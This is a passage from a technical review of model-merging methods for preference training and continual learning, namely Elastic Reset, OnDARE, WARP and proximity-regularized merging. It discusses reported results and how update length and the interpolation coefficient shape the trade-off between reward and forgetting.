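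In its developers' fairly small tests, Elastic Reset reached a higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps. It beat every baseline on a mock sentiment task built from film reviews and produced a better technical question-answering chatbot from LLaMA-7B. Lin and colleagues included a moving average modelled on Elastic Reset in their OpenLLaMA-3B comparison, where interpolating once at the end had a better trade-off curve than nearly every other method.

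### Merging at every step

Because a single merge after preference training costs some of the reward, Alibaba's Qwen team merges at every training step in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*. Their method uses the parent $\theta_0$, which already follows instructions, and the pre-trained base model $\theta_b$ it came from. Let $\tau = \theta_0 - \theta_b$, and let $u_k$ be the update that an ordinary optimiser would make at step $k$. The main variant, OnDARE, takes the step

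$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + (1-a)\,F(u_k) + a\,F(\tau)$$

where $F$ keeps each entry with a fixed probability and sets the rest to zero, and $a$ is a very small weight. A second variant, OnTIES, keeps the largest entries instead of random ones and resolves conflicts where the two terms have opposite signs.

This method resembles adding a safety vector over many steps. Despite its name, it does not repeatedly interpolate toward the parent. Interpolation would add $a(\theta_0-\theta_k)$, which is zero at the parent and grows with distance. The term $aF(\tau)$ has the same average size everywhere, and at the parent it pushes the model further in the direction of its earlier instruction training. The team first tried merging the whole model at each step, but training was unstable.

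They tested the method with DPO on three models. The first row for each model gives scores after ordinary DPO, and the other rows give changes from those scores. The benchmark average covers mathematics, code, knowledge and other older skills, while MT-Bench and AlpacaEval measure chat quality.

| Model | Method | Benchmark average | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | Ordinary DPO | 41.8 | 4.59 | 4.79 |
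| | Adjusted KL penalty | +0.4 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| | One interpolation at the end | +0.2 | −0.03 | −0.96 |
| | OnDARE | +0.5 | +0.24 | +0.05 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Ordinary DPO | 58.4 | 7.18 | 11.66 |
| | Adjusted KL penalty | +0.1 | −0.23 | +0.08 |
| | One interpolation at the end | −0.2 | −0.28 | −1.65 |
| | OnDARE | +1.1 | +0.12 | +0.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary DPO | 58.0 | 8.04 | 24.10 |
| | Adjusted KL penalty | +1.0 | +0.08 | −1.02 |
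| | One interpolation at the end | −1.2 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| | OnDARE | +1.3 | +0.19 | +1.57 |

OnDARE was the only method in the table to improve all nine scores. But ordinary DPO had not lowered the three parents' benchmark averages (41.8, 57.3 and 57.7), so there was little overall forgetting to prevent, although some individual skills did get worse.

It is also unclear how much the merging contributed. A baseline that drops part of the gradient and adds nothing from the parent raised Llama's MT-Bench score by 0.14 and its AlpacaEval score by 1.04, a large part of OnDARE's gain. The best reported benchmark average was at $a = 5\times10^{-7}$, where even 10,000 steps would add at most 0.5% of τ. It is surprising that so small an addition matters, though the scores did change with $a$.

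In one of two further experiments on combining methods, the optimiser merged only once every 5 to 200 steps. As merging became rarer, MT-Bench scores fell toward those of ordinary training, while the benchmark average fell less. Frequent merging therefore helped reward more than retention.

In the other, the team weakened DPO's KL penalty on Qwen1.5-7B and found that merging with OnTIES helped much more when the penalty was weak. At β = 0.1, OnTIES and ordinary training performed about equally. When β was lowered to 0.001, ordinary training produced a model that scored 6.25 on MT-Bench, well below its parent, while the OnTIES model stayed above 6.9 and kept more of the old skills.

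### WARP

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, combined a KL anchor, averaging across runs and interpolation toward the parent. They worked at Google DeepMind and trained the company's Gemma 7B model by reinforcement learning. Each round of WARP has three stages:

1. Train two or more copies of the model separately. Each has a KL penalty, but the reference is a moving average of that copy's own weights instead of the frozen parent.
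2. Merge the copies by spherical interpolation.
3. Interpolate the merged model toward the one that began the round, usually at α = 0.3. The result begins the next round.

At an averaging rate of 0.01, the moving reference retains little of the parent after the first few hundred steps of a 9,000-step run. If the model moves steadily, the reference trails it by about 100 steps. The penalty then limits how fast the model changes, but no longer limits how far it ends up from the parent. Elastic Reset has the opposite effect because it keeps restoring the parent's share.

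With the frozen parent as reference, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and −0.46 for β = 0.01 (higher is better). The weaker penalty, β = 0.01, matched the moving reference while the model was still close to its parent, but the reward kept rising with the moving reference. With no penalty, the KL divergence from the parent reached the researchers' cutoff of 200 after about 1,000 steps.

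For an equal mixture of two equally long task vectors, spherical interpolation and ordinary averaging give the same direction and differ only in length. The copies saw the same prompts in different orders, and their task vectors were nearly perpendicular. The ordinary average of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length 0.71, and spherical interpolation rescales it to length 1. The ordinary average is therefore the spherical merge interpolated toward the parent at α = 0.71. This accounts for Ramé and colleagues' finding that spherical merging gives a higher reward at a slightly higher KL divergence. WARP applies the merge layer by layer, so the factor varies a little between layers.

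The third stage gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than stopping the training runs early. Longer training improved the trade-off even close to the parent, provided that the interpolation afterward used a smaller α. Merging more than two copies, up to five, improved it further.

On a quadratic loss, repeating the rounds would achieve no more than a single interpolation could, if every run reached the minimum. Each round would move the model 30% of the remaining distance to the minimum, so three rounds would equal one interpolation at α = 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66. In the experiments, repetition did help, with diminishing returns. Raters compared answers with those of another model, Mixtral, on a scale where "slightly better" counts as 0.5. A single run with the moving reference scored 0.07, while WARP scored 0.13 after one round, 0.18 after three and 0.17 after five.

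The first three rounds took 46,000 training steps across both copies, about five times as many as one 9,000-step run, and the comparison has no single run of 46,000 steps. The evidence about retention is also indirect, because Ramé and colleagues use KL divergence from the parent as a proxy for forgetting. They also report that WARP scored 66.8% on school maths problems and Gemma 7B 1.1 scored 55.6%, but the latter is a separately trained release, not WARP's parent.

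Google later used an improved version of WARP as one of three methods in Gemma 3's reinforcement learning (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). This may help explain why Gemma-3 tolerated interpolation better than Llama-3.1-8B in Hu and colleagues' tests, but nobody has tested the idea, and WARP mixes in a fine-tuned starting model, whereas Hu and colleagues used the raw pre-trained one.

Simple merges are also still used. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) interpolates a Qwen3.5-9B model, fine-tuned for one customer-support task, with its base. It uses α = 0.5 for consistency but recommends choosing α according to how much the other support tasks matter.

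### Anchoring each update before merging it

The most direct test of anchoring followed by interpolation comes from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When the Merge Coefficient Stops Mattering*. An image classifier learns new categories in batches and can't store old images. For each batch, their method, proximity-regularized merging (PRM), freezes the current model and trains a fresh pair of LoRA matrices, together with a classifier for the new categories. It minimises

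$$L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\big(\lVert A-A_0\rVert^2+\lVert B-B_0\rVert^2\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.01$$

where $A_0$ and $B_0$ are the starting values and $B_0$ is zero. It then adds 80% of the learned change to the model:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + 0.8\,BA$$

This is interpolation at α = 0.8, with the model from the previous batch as the parent.

PRM builds on an earlier method called P&M, which has no distance penalty. Both randomly rescale the LoRA change during training, so that the model also learns to do well when only part of the change is present. Open-VCLIP has a similar step. P&M doesn't fix α but computes it from Fisher information. A related method, BECAME, has a simpler formula that shows the idea. Let $\delta$ be the new update, and let $F_{\text{new}}$ and $F_{\text{old}}$ be the importance of each weight to the new and old tasks. Measured from each task's own optimum, the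 merged model's excess loss is roughly

$$\tfrac12(1-\alpha)^2\sum_i F_{\text{new},i}\,\delta_i^2 + \tfrac12\alpha^2\sum_i F_{\text{old},i}\,\delta_i^2$$

which is lowest at

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_i F_{\text{new},i}\,\delta_i^2}{\sum_i (F_{\text{new},i}+F_{\text{old},i})\,\delta_i^2}$$

An update that disturbs important old weights therefore gets a smaller α, and nobody needs to test the old tasks.

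The main experiments use ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, paintings and other renderings of 200 ImageNet categories. The table shows accuracy on all 200 after the last batch, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Anchor | Merging | 5 batches | 10 batches | 20 batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | None | α = 1 | 73.0% | 66.5% | 56.9% |
| EWC on one shared LoRA | EWC | None | 81.2% | 78.1% | 72.1% |
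| Running average | None | α shrinks with each batch | 81.9% | 80.2% | 76.7% |
| MagMax | None | Largest change per weight | 79.4% | 79.1% | 77.1% |
| P&M | None | Computed α | 82.0% | 80.0% | 76.6% |
| PRM | Distance penalty | α = 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.3% | 78.1% |
| PRM, computed α | Distance penalty | Computed α | 81.6% | 80.9% | 77.9% |

Combining the two remedies beat using either alone by about a point with 10 or 20 batches, but made no real difference with 5. Across seven combinations of dataset and batch count, accuracy averaged over the whole sequence of batches was 86.9% for PRM and 86.4% for P&M.

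The experiment also lets us check whether the benefits add up. The next table gives accuracy averaged over the sequence for 10 batches, with and without the penalty. The first network was pre-trained on ImageNet and the second is CLIP.

| Network | α | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-trained | 0.8 | 82.3% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet-trained | Computed | 85.6% | 86.0% |
| CLIP | 0.8 | 60.8% | 84.1% |
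| CLIP | Computed | 77.5% | 85.6% |

Computing α and using the penalty together gains little over the penalty alone. On CLIP, computing α alone gains 17 points, the penalty alone gains 23, and the two together gain 25. On the ImageNet-trained network, computing α adds nothing to the penalty's benefit. Both remedies mostly repair the same damage, which comes from adding too large a change to the model.

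### A smaller update or a better-directed one

The study's title refers to how little the choice of α matters after anchored training. Liu, Sun and colleagues tried 20 values of α between 0 and 0.95 on the ImageNet-trained network. Accuracy was within one point of the best for 44% of the values with P&M and 91% with PRM.

The penalty could have this effect by making the update smaller or by turning it in a safer direction. To separate the two, the researchers trained CLIP on four batches without the penalty, then trained the resulting model on the fifth batch twice, once with the penalty and once without. They rescaled each update to the length of the other.

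| Update | Length | Accuracy at α = 0.8 | Gap between best and worst α, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 11.72 | 66.7% | 17.8 |
| Without penalty, shrunk | 1.56 | 76.5% | 2.4 |
| With penalty | 1.56 | 77.3% | 3.1 |
| With penalty, stretched | 11.72 | 14.1% | 70.0 |

Shrinking the unanchored update recovered 9.8 of the 10.5 points that separated it from the anchored one. The anchored update's direction was, if anything, worse, since per unit of length it interfered about ten times as much with weights that mattered to the earlier batches. The collapse in the last row is weaker evidence about direction, because stretching made the update more than seven times as long as it was after training.

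Shrinking an update is the same as interpolating. The shrunk update at α = 0.8 is the original unanchored update at α ≈ 0.11, so a small enough α would have achieved nearly as much as the penalty. The anchored update is only 13% as long as the unanchored one, and this change of scale accounts for most of the wider range of usable α. The wider range is still useful to a developer who must fix α in advance and has no old data to test it on.

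The choice of α also explains the remaining gap. At α = 0.8, the unanchored update was 10.7 points below its best accuracy and the anchored one was 0.3 points below, but both reached about 77.5% at their best values of α.

That result is for one merge, but over the full sequence of ten, the penalty still improved CLIP by 8 points with α set by P&M's rule. The rule may have set α poorly, or the penalty may have a benefit that builds up from batch to batch.

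One possible source is the classifiers. In a test on the ImageNet-trained network, the researchers set α to 0, which removed all the LoRA changes from the model. Accuracy over the sequence was 76.6% with P&M but still 84.5% with PRM, which reached 86.4% after merging. They conclude that much of the improvement is already present in the update before merging. But if the updates were absent during testing, the difference must come from the classifiers trained alongside them. When α is reduced, a classifier trained with a large update loses some of the features it relies on, whereas a small update keeps the training features close to those of the final model.

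On CLIP, accuracy was highest when the penalty weight λ was between 0.003 and 0.01. It fell at much larger values because the model could no longer learn the new categories properly.

### Why Thomson favoured strong training

Chen and colleagues got their best results with Thomson by training strongly and then keeping less of the new weights in the merge. PRM instead makes a deliberately small update and keeps most of it. The experiments differ in almost every respect.

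| | PRM | Thomson |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Image classifier, about 86 million parameters | Language models, 35 and 397 billion parameters |
| Weights trained | Small LoRA matrices in the attention layers | All |
| Number of merges | 5 to 20 in sequence | One |
| α | Fixed at 0.8 | Chosen by testing values from 0.1 to 1 |
| Old data | None | About a third of the text was replay |
| How training was restrained | Distance penalty | Lower learning rate or less text |
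| After merging | Testing | Preference training and reinforcement learning |

Much of the conflict disappears when α can vary. The merged model's distance from its parent is what matters, and it equals the length of the update times α. A long update with a small α can therefore end up as close to the parent as a short one with a large α, and in the CLIP test the two combinations did equally well after a single merge. Chen and colleagues could choose α by measuring old abilities, so they had less to gain from shortening the update before merging.

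A long sequence of merges makes this harder, because without old data the developer has to guess α every time and the errors accumulate. PRM's lead over P&M on ImageNet-R grew from almost nothing with 5 batches to 1.4 points with 10 and 1.5 with 20. On CLIP, with a computed α, the lead grew from 7.1 points to 8.8 and 9.1 for the same batch counts. The batches also became smaller as their number rose, so this is only weak evidence that anchoring helps most when merges are frequent.

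The amount of new learning also matters. The ImageNet-trained network had already learned the 200 categories from photographs and did nearly as well with no LoRA changes merged, so a penalty that kept its updates small did little harm to its performance. Thomson had to learn legal and tax material from up to 200 billion tokens, and a penalty strong enough to keep the update small might have prevented that learning, as a large λ did for the image classifier.

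Chen and colleagues' weaker runs don't test anchoring either. Those models may not have finished learning, whereas a model trained with a distance penalty can train for as long as the strongest run.

Thomson's recipe also combined anchoring, in the form of replay, with interpolation, and its combination was perhaps better than PRM's. PRM's penalty mainly shortened the update, which interpolation can do after training, whereas replay and output penalties can also change the update's direction.

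Researchers could test this by training copies of one language model with each anchor at several strengths, for the same number of steps, and then interpolating every result at closely spaced values of α. If an anchor only shortens the update, its models will fall on the same trade-off curve as the unanchored model. If it also improves the direction, their curve will be higher. A smaller model would be sensible, since Chen and colleagues put the GPU cost of the larger Thomson's final run alone at just under $450,000.

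WARP offers some support for strong training in the meantime. Its runs used a KL anchor loose enough to let the model move far from its parent, and longer runs followed by a smaller α gave better results at every distance from the parent. WARP's further rounds of training could also repair damage from merging, as could Thomson's later preference training and reinforcement learning. Such training can restore a skill that the merge weakened, but it is less likely to supply legal knowledge that the model never learned. PRM's image classifier had no repair stage, so if a merge damaged its performance on an old category, the damage remained unless a later merge happened to help.
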